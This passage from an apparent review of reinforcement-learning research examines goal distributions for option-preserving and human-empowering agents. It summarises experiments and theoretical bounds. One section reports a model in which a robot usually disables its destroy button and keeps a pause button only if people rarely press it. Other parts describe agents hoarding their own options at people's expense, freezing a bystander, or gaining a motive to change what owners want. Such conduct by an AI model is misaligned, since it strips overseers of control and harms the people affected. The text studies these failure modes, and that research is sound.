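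VISR, an older method, implicitly assumes that goals are distributed as white noise. It trains features and policies together so that the states an agent visits reveal as much as possible about which code it is following. This objective, like empowerment, measures information and includes no explicit goals. Ollivier found that, apart from a scaling detail, VISR maximizes average performance over white-noise goals.

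### One feature, two rooms

Ollivier also worked out which feature the agent would learn if it could have only one and could go directly to any state and stay there. Under any Gaussian distribution, including white noise and the Dirichlet distribution, the best strategy is to compare the rewards in two states, ignore every other state, and go to the one with the higher reward.

The renovated room shows why. Suppose the robot can make any of the five rooms, and their rewards are independent standard normal numbers (mean 0, variance 1). A robot that knew all five rewards would get 1.16 on average. With one feature, it would get 0.56 by comparing only the bedroom with the gym, but only 0.36 by comparing the average reward of the quiet rooms with that of the noisy rooms and making a room from the better group. Comparing the groups does worse, although it may seem the more sensible use of a single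 number, because averages of several random numbers vary less than the numbers themselves.

Even when rewards within each group have a correlation of 0.8, comparing one quiet room with one noisy room scores 0.56, higher than the 0.53 for the sensible feature, which compares the group averages. Correlation affects only which two states the agent checks. Under the Dirichlet distribution, the agent prefers two states that are far apart, because nearby states, such as an intact vase and a broken one, have similar rewards and comparing them would reveal little.

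A robot with the bedroom-and-gym feature encodes an owner's wish for a study as zero, so it estimates the value of that goal as zero in every state. If a penalty used these estimates, the robot could make studies, nurseries and workshops impossible without being penalized.

The full analysis covers only one feature, while real systems use dozens or more. Ollivier expects a similar tendency with more features, because training creates a feedback loop in which the policy goes where a feature is high and the feature then rises wherever the policy goes. The result should hold approximately in ordinary environments if the agent can reach every state and stay there, and if γ is close to 1.

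A goal distribution in which owners want single rooms has the opposite effect, because features have to be nonzero nearly everywhere or the code will fail to register most goals. The feature that numbers the rooms from −2 to 2 distinguishes all five single-room goals and still scores 0.50 under random rewards, so a robot trained on both kinds of goal could serve the single-room goals while losing little performance on the others. This is the main argument for mixtures. They are also easy to train on, since the objective is an average over goals and the agent can alternate between distributions. However, Ollivier ran no experiments and considers it unclear how far mixing solves the problem.

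Another remedy is to penalize large differences in performance between goals. Ollivier shows that, under white noise, this amounts to penalizing policies that spend their time in only a few states. The agent would then spread its time across more states, although it isn't obvious how to build this penalty into the training of successor features.

### Experiments with different training rewards

Frans and colleagues had tested mixtures a year earlier. Their agent uses a network to compress 32 examples of states and their rewards into a code. They trained it on three kinds of made-up reward: reaching a recorded state, random linear functions of the state, and the outputs of small neural networks with random weights. They tried every combination of the three on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, keeping the total amount of training the same.

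In the tests, the robot had to reach given locations, move in a given direction, follow rewards from a random noise generator, or walk three hand-designed paths. The maximum score is 100.

| Training rewards | Locations | Directions | Noise | Paths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Linear only | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Random networks only | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
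| Goals and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| Goals and networks | 52.0 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 |
| Linear and networks | 8.0 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |

An agent trained only to reach states was the best at reaching locations but did very poorly at walking a path. Mixing goals with linear rewards raised the average score from 26 or 32 to 47. Adding random networks to that mixture made no clear difference, since the averages vary by about 7 points between training runs.

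The average depends on a goal distribution too, because it weights each kind of test equally. If reaching locations made up more than about 73% of the tests, training on goals alone would score highest. The training rewards also resembled some of the tests, which probably explains why agents trained without linear rewards could hardly follow a direction.

Each kind of reward also needed some adjustment. Frans and colleagues made most linear rewards depend on only a few parts of the state, because simple functions seemed more useful. In the maze, they removed the robot's position from the linear rewards because the position's large numerical scale made training unstable. They call their choice of distribution "somewhat ad hoc" and say it is unclear whether a best general choice exists. In speed tests on two other simulated bodies, the forward-backward method outscored their mixture 64 to 34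 and 51 to 20. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the rewards.

*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) provides a more direct test. It kept each system's features and network designs the same and changed only how the system drew its training codes. Systems normally draw these codes uniformly from all possible directions. If the features are uncorrelated and equally spread, white noise gives the same distribution of directions, so the experiment in effect tested the white-noise distribution.

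Bendib and colleagues suspected that most random directions have little relation to anything the agent can do. They proved that with d features and codes of length 1, the average variance in performance between policies is the total variance of the behavior divided by d. If behavior varies in five independent ways, each with variance 1, the average variance is 0.1 with 50 features and 0.005 with 1,000. Smaller differences make it harder for the agent to tell good policies from bad ones.

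The formula depends partly on scale. Multiplying every code by the square root of d would cancel the shrinkage without changing the best policies. But it would also magnify reward differences that no behavior controls, so rescaling alone may not help.

One alternative takes training goals from recorded behavior. It cuts the recordings into pieces of random length, adds up the discounted features along each piece, and scales the result to length 1 to produce a code. It then fits a smooth distribution to these codes and draws training goals from it. Across several ways of learning features, this method improved average performance by 20% and did better in 13 of 15 comparisons. With 750 or 1,000 features, agents trained on uniform codes failed almost completely in two of the three environments, while agents trained with the new method did not.

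| Source of training goals | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions equally | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recordings | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Pieces of recordings | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Smooth distribution fitted to the pieces | 579 | 611 | 704 |

The names refer to simulated bodies that the agent must make walk, run, flip or jump. Results for the four-legged Quadruped varied so much between runs that any improvement over uniform codes there is uncertain.

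Goals drawn from whole recordings did worst on the Quadruped. Bendib and colleagues explain that the Quadruped has trouble recovering once something goes wrong, so a whole recording consists mostly of failure, and the agent trains for goals that reward failure.

Mixing uniform codes back in lowered performance for almost every method, which seems to conflict with the maze results. The results probably differ because linear rewards gave the maze robot practice at something the tests required, while uniform codes mostly added goals that all achievable behaviors serve about equally well. Training on those goals took time away from useful ones. Variety in a goal distribution helps only when it covers goals that people might have.

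The tests all involved ordinary movements, which also favored goals taken from behavior. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method may neglect things the agent could do but rarely did in the recordings. Krakovna and colleagues' stored goals had the same gap.

### Preparing for every reward function

A high average can hide goals that the agent serves badly. Theorists have therefore asked how much exploration an agent needs before it can serve any reward function at all. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm with such a guarantee, even if an opponent chooses the reward functions after seeing the data:

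1. For each state and time step, give a reward of 1 for being there then and 0 otherwise, and train policies to collect it.
2. Pick repeatedly among the trained policies at random, follow each one, and record what happens.
3. Use the records to estimate the probability of every transition between states.
4. When a reward function arrives, plan with the estimated probabilities.

The algorithm trains on state-indicator goals, each of which gives reward only for reaching a particular state, but its guarantee covers every reward function. The goals serve only to make the agent visit all the states it can reach, so that it can estimate the transition probabilities accurately. It can then use those estimates to plan for whichever reward function it is given.

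The number of episodes needed depends on the number of states S, the number of actions A, the number of steps H in an episode, and the largest acceptable shortfall in total reward, ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. Jin and colleagues proved that about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough and that at least about H²S²A/ε² are necessary. Later algorithms reduced the sufficient number to about H³S²A/ε². Ridel and Cohen proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) that no algorithm can do substantially better if transition probabilities may change from step to step.

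A fixed list of goals requires far fewer episodes. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) shows that about log(N) × H⁵SA/ε² episodes are enough for N goals. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) lowers the exponent of H for lists that aren't enormous. The comparison of the best current results below leaves out constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

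| Reward functions to serve | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| One, known in advance | H³SA/ε² |
| A fixed list of moderate length | H³SA/ε² |
| Any | H³S²A/ε² |

Preparing for any reward function takes S times as many attempts as preparing for one fixed reward function, or 1,000 times as many in a world of 1,000 states. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 rooms with nearly equal chances. For one fixed reward function, the agent needs only the action's average reward, which takes about 1/ε² attempts to estimate. For any reward function, it needs every room's probability, which takes about 1,000/ε² attempts, because a later owner might want exactly those rooms that the action leads to slightly more often.

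Li and colleagues consider the guarantee for every reward function too conservative when only a few matter. A secondary term of H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε makes their own result less practical. With 100 states (S), 4 actions (A) and 10 steps (H), this term outweighs the main term unless ε is below about 10⁻¹¹. Ridel and Cohen reduced it to H⁴S²A/ε, which raises the threshold to about 0.001.

Adding goals to the list requires little extra data. The bound that Zhang and colleagues proved on the amount of data needed depends on the number of goals only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand goals to a million at most doubles the bound. They also showed that the amount needed must grow somewhat with the number of goals if the agent sees only noisy samples of each reward, because a longer list makes it more likely that at least one estimate will be badly wrong by chance. Data requirements therefore give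 a designer little reason to leave a plausible goal off the list.

If an option-preserving agent knew its optimal value for every goal to within ε, its average over any goal distribution would also be accurate to within ε, and the designer could change the goal weights later without retraining it. But the guarantee of Jin and colleagues applies only to values at the start of an episode. It excludes states that the agent has very little chance of reaching under any policy, because they hardly affect those values. After a rare accident, the agent may find itself in such a state, with poor estimates of which options it has left.

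The theory also assumes a small world with a countable list of states, where every episode starts afresh. The algorithm first trains the agent to reach each state as reliably as it can, and in the renovated room those states include ashes. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a real house the robot would have to cause the side effects it was learning to avoid. A designer would therefore need a simulator or recordings of what others have done in that house.

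## Whose goals count: distributions over human goals

AUP, the future-task reward and POWER all measure the agent's own abilities. An agent more capable than people may therefore protect its own options at their expense, even if its goal distribution puts the right weights on the right goals.

This would matter less if the robot always did as people asked, since they could then use its abilities. But that requires a robot that obeys, keeps working and has enough time to help everyone. A more direct approach is to measure what people can do.

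### The next person's abilities

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, give an agent extra reward at the end of its task for leaving the world in a state s that suits other people:

α × Σ P(V) × V(s), summed over all value functions V.

A value function gives the reward someone can expect from each state, so it combines a goal with that person's abilities. The distribution P(V) assigns a weight to each value function, and it can cover several people or several goals that one person might have. It can also allow for people's mistakes, whereas the option value formula assumes that they pursue each goal perfectly. The "caring coefficient" α sets how much other people count relative to the agent's own reward.

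They tested this in a simulated kitchen where one agent prepares food and another uses the kitchen afterward. For comparison, a second version of the first agent acted as if it would do the next agent's task itself, as in the future-task reward. Each cell below gives the first agent's extra steps, then the next agent's.

| Situation | No extra reward | First agent's abilities | Next agent's abilities |
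|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: an open fridge spoils the food | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next agent has an allergy | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next agent is shorter | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the oven needs preheating | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

When the first agent imagined itself as the next cook, it wiped the kitchen down but didn't disinfect it, because it had no allergy. It also put the salt on the top shelf, which it could reach easily. In these runs the first agent knew exactly what the next one wanted, so the differences come from whose ability it measured.

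When the agent is uncertain, the result also depends on how it combines the value functions. In another test, six agents with different entrances all want to play with one doll, and the first agent must decide where to leave it. If it averages the six value functions equally, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it considers only the worst-off agent, it shortens the longest walk. If it gets credit only for avoiding losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the six.

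Equal weights can still leave people out, starting with those who take the most effort to serve. In a third test, five agents might need a key, and the first agent could store it in one of three places. With α = 1, it chose the nearest place, which two of the five could enter. With α = 5, it walked to a room open to four of them, and with α = 25, it walked further to a common area that all five could use. Access for the fifth agent raises the average by only 0.2, so it is worth one step at α = 5 and five steps at α = 25.

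Even a small amount of care for another agent can help it a lot, though. In an earlier version of *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) had two agents share one key at the same time. When the first agent ignored the second, it left with the key, and they scored −24 and −123. When it returned the key, they scored −25 and −33, so returning it is worthwhile for any α above 1/90. Above α = 1, the first agent let the second go first, and they scored −33 and −25, which left the total unchanged.

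They assumed that the agent already had a suitable distribution and suggested that designers might get one by watching the environment, simulating it or asking many people. They also warned that the scale of rewards may differ greatly between people, so the agent could serve some people much more than others.

### Goals as sets of states

Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem of scale by treating a goal as a set of states, which the world is either in or not. "The room is quiet" is the set of all states with a quiet room. A person's capability for goal g is 1 if the current state belongs to g. Otherwise it is

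C(g, s) = γ × the expected value of C(g, s′) at the next step.

This is a discounted probability of success. It depends on how a person with that goal would really behave and on what the robot and everyone else would do. The robot needs a model of this behavior but makes no guess about which goal the person has. The person's power, in bits, is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g.

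The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to reliable success. At ζ = 2, their preferred value, a free choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. If a coin decides between the same two outcomes whatever the person does, each capability is 1/2 and the situation is worth −1 bit.

The formula follows from a list of axioms, two of which concern the goal distribution. Coverage requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal. Neutrality requires that power depend only on how many goals a person can attain and how well, not on which goals they are, which in effect gives every possible goal equal weight.

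The axioms still leave the designer a lot of freedom, because goals can be broad or narrow and can overlap. In the renovated room, with reliable conversions, no discounting and only goals about the finished room, three possible lists give these results:

| Possible goals | Power in condition A | Power in condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five uses | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| "A quiet room" and "a noisy room" | 0 bits | 0 bits |
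| Every nonempty set of uses | 4.81 bits | 4.58 bits |

The last list has 31 goals, including vague ones such as "a study or a gym". Condition A can satisfy 28 of them and condition B can satisfy 24. Including every conceivable goal reduces A's lead from 0.58 bits to 0.22 because either condition can satisfy most vague goals.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the result if some goals come in many more variations than others. In an appendix they offer a way to avoid choosing one, by making each state in the robot's model a goal of its own. If the future branches like a tree, the robot can then calculate power one step at a time, without going through a list:

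2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ Pr(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Pr(s′) is the person's chance of reaching s′ when they try. When different paths can lead to the same state, the formula counts paths instead of states. This saves a lot of computation, but it lets whoever builds the model choose the goals. Suppose a person presses the buttons in the earlier example of the wall and the paint sprayer. With no discounting, the formula counts 2,047 possible continuations over the ten days, or 11 bits. If the sprayer is disconnected, it counts 11 continuations, or 3.5 bits. A robot using this measure would try very hard to protect the sprayer, even for someone who cares only about the final color.

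### How many options to offer

Unlike empowerment, this measure counts human error against an option. Suppose a robot chooses the length of a menu on which every option satisfies a different goal. In a standard model of human error, a person picks the intended option from k of them with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The person's power is

log₂ k + ζ × log₂[e^β/(e^β + k − 1)].

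The first term grows as the menu gets longer, while the second falls as mistakes become more likely. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). At β = 3 and ζ = 2 this is 19.1, so the robot offers 19 options. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the intended one | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
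| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

Nineteen options still seems like too many for someone who then gets the wrong thing almost half the time. This is partly because of the exponent. At ζ = 3, the menu shrinks to nine or ten options, and the person succeeds about 70% of the time. It is also because the options are weighted equally, so the nineteenth counts as much as the first even if hardly anyone wants it.

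The weights matter less when a procedure treats all goals alike. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong command 10% of the time. At γ = 0.99, acting on the first command gives the person a capability of 0.89 for either goal. Asking once for confirmation raises this to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay. The robot should therefore ask once, no matter how likely A is relative to B.

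### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also examine whether a robot would let a person switch it off. In their model, a person has y bits of power over ordinary goals while the robot is helping and x bits otherwise. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button, which it expects the person to use with probabilities p and q at each step. They find that the robot will usually disable the destroy button but leave the pause button working, unless p, q or the value of its help is too large.

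The robot has a reason to leave a button working only because of four extra goals on the list, one for each combination of paused or running and destroyed or intact. With these goals, a working pause button doubles the number of things the person can attain, which adds 1 bit. The cost is the chance of losing y − x bits while the robot is paused. When x and y are large, the pause button is worth keeping if

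γ × p × (y − x) < 1.

With y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, the robot keeps the pause button if p is below about 1/11, a threshold found numerically. If p is 5%, the paper's approximation implies that the robot also keeps the destroy button only if q is below about 0.1%. The robot therefore leaves the person both buttons only if the person rarely presses them. If no goal on the list concerned the robot's condition, the pause button would add no power, and the robot would disable it whenever it expected the person to press it.

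Even the figure of 1/11 may be too optimistic. The proof raises the number of bits to a power, but the objective defined earlier in the paper raises 2 to a power that depends on the number of bits. With that objective, the condition for keeping the pause button becomes

γ × p × (2^(a(y − x)) − 1) < 2^a − 1,

where a reflects how strongly the robot avoids unequal power between people and over time. At a = 1 and a difference of 10 bits, p would have to be below about 0.1%.

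The main weakness of this model is that the robot's help always increases the person's power, and no list of goals fixes this. A pause never prevents harm, so the button has value only if people might want a paused robot for its own sake. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting randomly or even minimizing human power. That would give people a practical reason to stop it, whatever their goals.

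*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) reports the one simulation of this approach. A person on a small grid wanted to reach a cell behind a locked door, and only the robot could pick up the key. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the robot can learn a useful sequence without guessing the person's goal. But it's a weak test of the goal weights, because almost any distribution that included the cells behind the door would favor opening it.

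Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in a robot's model could produce "convenient" goal sets and lead to "wishful thinking", in which the robot believes it is empowering people when it isn't. Some errors raise the score more than others. Dropping a goal that nobody can attain leaves the score unchanged, while splitting an easy goal into ten versions raises it by up to 3.3 bits. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the whole approach, including its choice of goals.

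### Tests of empowering assistants

Other researchers have trained assistants to raise a person's empowerment, usually with simulated people. *AvE* (2020) introduced a method that simulates random actions and measures the variance of the final states. A bonus for higher variance helped simulated pilots land more often in the game Lunar Lander, where the pilot and the assistant steered the same spacecraft.

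Variance implies an unusual goal distribution because it increases with the distance between outcomes. Suppose random actions are equally likely to take a person to any position they can reach. The variance is 25 if they can reach only positions 0 and 10, but 10 if they can reach every whole number from 0 to 10, even though they then have nine more options.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces these simulations with neural networks that learn to predict how the person's actions affect later states. The first test used a grid where an assistant moves blocks out of a person's way. With two blocks, the new method eventually did about as well as the older one. With more blocks, it did much better, while the older method did worse than random movement. The second test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained by imitation.

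| Kitchen layout | Learned empowerment | Inferred reward | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred a reward scored at most about one point better than a random one in two layouts, and much worse in the third. The results therefore show that maximizing empowerment can beat poor inference, but they are little evidence of how it would compare with an assistant that was good at inferring what the cook wanted.

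*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. Its method cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the code that follows. It then finds the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to suggest exactly that much, so the assistant learns to write the obvious part and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

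The goal distribution here is the language model's prediction of what programmers write. The model's input included the code so far but not the problem it was meant to solve, so its predictions had to cover everything the program might become. The assistant fills in text where most of the likely programs continue the same way, which suits common goals better than rare ones. This method also treats any unpredictable text as an important choice, so the assistant may stop as readily before a variable name as before a choice of algorithm.

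On 554 programming problems, the method raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on ordinary continuations. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, comparing the assistant with an untrained model limited to short suggestions.

| Result | Trained to empower | Untrained, short suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
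| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People also tended to find its suggestions more relevant (61%), but that difference could easily be chance. The new assistant had a higher acceptance rate but made fewer suggestions, so each person accepted only about 17 from it, compared with about 21 from the other. They seem to have preferred fewer interruptions. The probability threshold was about 80% with simulated programmers but about 6% with real ones, so the simulated gains may not carry over. The problems were also all competitive programming puzzles, which Ellis and colleagues note are unlike most everyday code.

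### Helping one person at another's expense

A distribution over one person's goals gives everyone else's goals zero weight. In one of the *Be Considerate* experiments, an agent gave so much weight to one neighbor's garden that it built a fence around it, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* cautions that designers must think about whom they empower, given how unequal power already is.

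Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how helping one person affects a bystander on small grids. A user and a bystander walk to goals that keep changing, and an assistant helps only the user. The researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment over the next three steps and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less influence over future states than with an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of layouts where this happened, out of 100 layouts for each kind of assistant.

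| What the assistant can do | Maximizes empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Any decrease counts, so an assistant that helped the bystander as often as it hurt them would score 50%. Most of the figures are therefore less alarming than they look. The exception is the 96% scored by the assistant that inferred the goal. It froze the bystander whenever they got near the user.

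An assistant focused on one goal has little reason to keep the rest of the grid open. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner where the user's goal never appeared. Both assistants left the bystander trapped, but the bystander lost more influence with the assistant that inferred the user's goal than with the one that maximized the user's control over future states. Yang and colleagues explain that the second assistant also gives the corner some value. A broad distribution over the user's goals can therefore protect other people by accident.

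The difference in freezing probably has another cause. The assistant that maximized empowerment predicted the future by assuming the bystander moved at random, so it planned around them. Yang and colleagues suspect that the other assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise.

A joint objective adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. In the 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which becomes harder as more people share the space.

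A plain sum lets a large gain for one person outweigh a loss for another. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that favors those with the least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all people.

Suppose a user has 3 bits and a bystander has 1, and the assistant could change this to 5 and 0. The sum would rise from 4 to 5, so an assistant that maximizes the sum would make the change. With ξ = 1, P would fall from 0.68 to −0.04, and no gain for the user could offset the loss of the bystander's last bit. This protection is weaker when more people are involved. Among three people with 1 bit each, the assistant would take away one person's last bit if doing so could raise the other two above 2 bits each.

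### Where the weights could come from

The broadest approach gives every possible goal equal weight, as the simulation with the locked door did. The robot then needs no information about people, but the protection it provides depends on how the designer divides up the world.

A robot can also learn about people's goals from how they left a room, as in the earlier example of the intact vases. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of a carpet with no footprints. The algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* models what people might have done before the robot arrived and infers which goals would explain the result.

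Suppose the robot in the renovated room begins with 70% of the weight on the workshop and gym. The carpet would be spotless 90% of the time if the owner wanted a quiet room and 10% of the time otherwise. Finding it spotless raises the weight on quiet rooms from 30% to 79%, so the robot now favors condition A. If nobody could have entered the room, the robot would learn nothing from a spotless carpet. The method therefore reveals least about people who had little control over the room, such as a tenant who wasn't allowed to change anything.

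The algorithm had to simulate every past that could have led to the present, which is practical only in small worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues trained neural networks to work backward instead in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). Given a single state from a simulated body performing a skill, their system could reproduce the skill. But a skill leaves much clearer evidence in a single state than a family's wishes for a spare room do.

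Feedback is more direct, but the robot has to interpret it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* reports that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected from it. Someone may scold a usually excellent robot for an ordinary performance and praise a clumsy one for the same performance. A robot that ignored these expectations when interpreting feedback would learn different goals from the same owner, depending on how well the owner expected it to perform.

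Heitzig and Potham expect designers to draw the list of possible goals from language models, which are trained on a lot of text about what people want. This uses information about people in general, so the robot wouldn't need data on a particular owner. The list could still miss goals that people rarely write about.

### What a narrower distribution gains and risks

The menu of 19 options shows what a robot gains by learning which goals are common. Suppose 90% of people want one of five equally popular options, and the other 14 options share the remaining 10%. If the robot squares the chance of success for each goal and multiplies it by that goal's weight, its best menu contains only the five popular options.

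| Menu | Success if the weights are right | Success if all 19 goals are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 options | 53% | 53% |
| The five popular options | 75% | 22% |

The short menu does better if more than about 63% of people want something on it. But even when the weights are right, one person in ten can't get what they want. With a menu, they can complain and the robot can add their option back. If the robot had torn out the carpet because few owners wanted a nursery, it couldn't restore that option so easily.

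Broad distributions have drawbacks too. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that a family with a child has fewer places to go on vacation, but that an assistant shouldn't discourage the family from having a child for that reason. An assistant could do so if its goal distribution gave every vacation its own weight. Putting more weight on having a child would help, but the assistant would have to know that this family wanted one.

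Heitzig and Potham suggest moving between the two approaches over time. The robot would start without knowing people's goals, update its weights as it observed them, and use the weighted average in place of the plain sum. A robot that learns quickly would behave like an ordinary assistant, while one that never learns would only protect options. They also mention "unlearning", which would let the weights drift back. For example, if the robot mixes in 5% of equal weights after every update, none of 19 goals ever falls below a weight of about 0.26%. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the person has a goal at that minimum then raises the goal's weight to 21%. Without the minimum, the weight could get so close to zero that even strong evidence of a change of mind would hardly move it.

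Letting the weights change with what people want could give the robot a reason to influence what they want. Suppose the room is in condition A, where the robot can provide only a study, and the owner is equally likely to want a study or a gym. The owner's expected capability is 1/2, and persuading the owner to want a study would raise it to 1. With fixed equal weights, persuasion would not raise expected capability, because the list of possible goals stays the same.

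Updating also can't undo an action the robot has already taken. Suppose it believes the owner wants a gym, and removing the carpet would lose all the task reward if the owner has any other goal. If the robot is 90% sure, asking first is worth up to 0.1 in task reward. If it is 99% sure, asking is worth only up to 0.01. A robot that is 99% sure but right only 90% of the time will remove the carpet without asking whenever asking would reduce the task reward by between 0.01 and 0.1.
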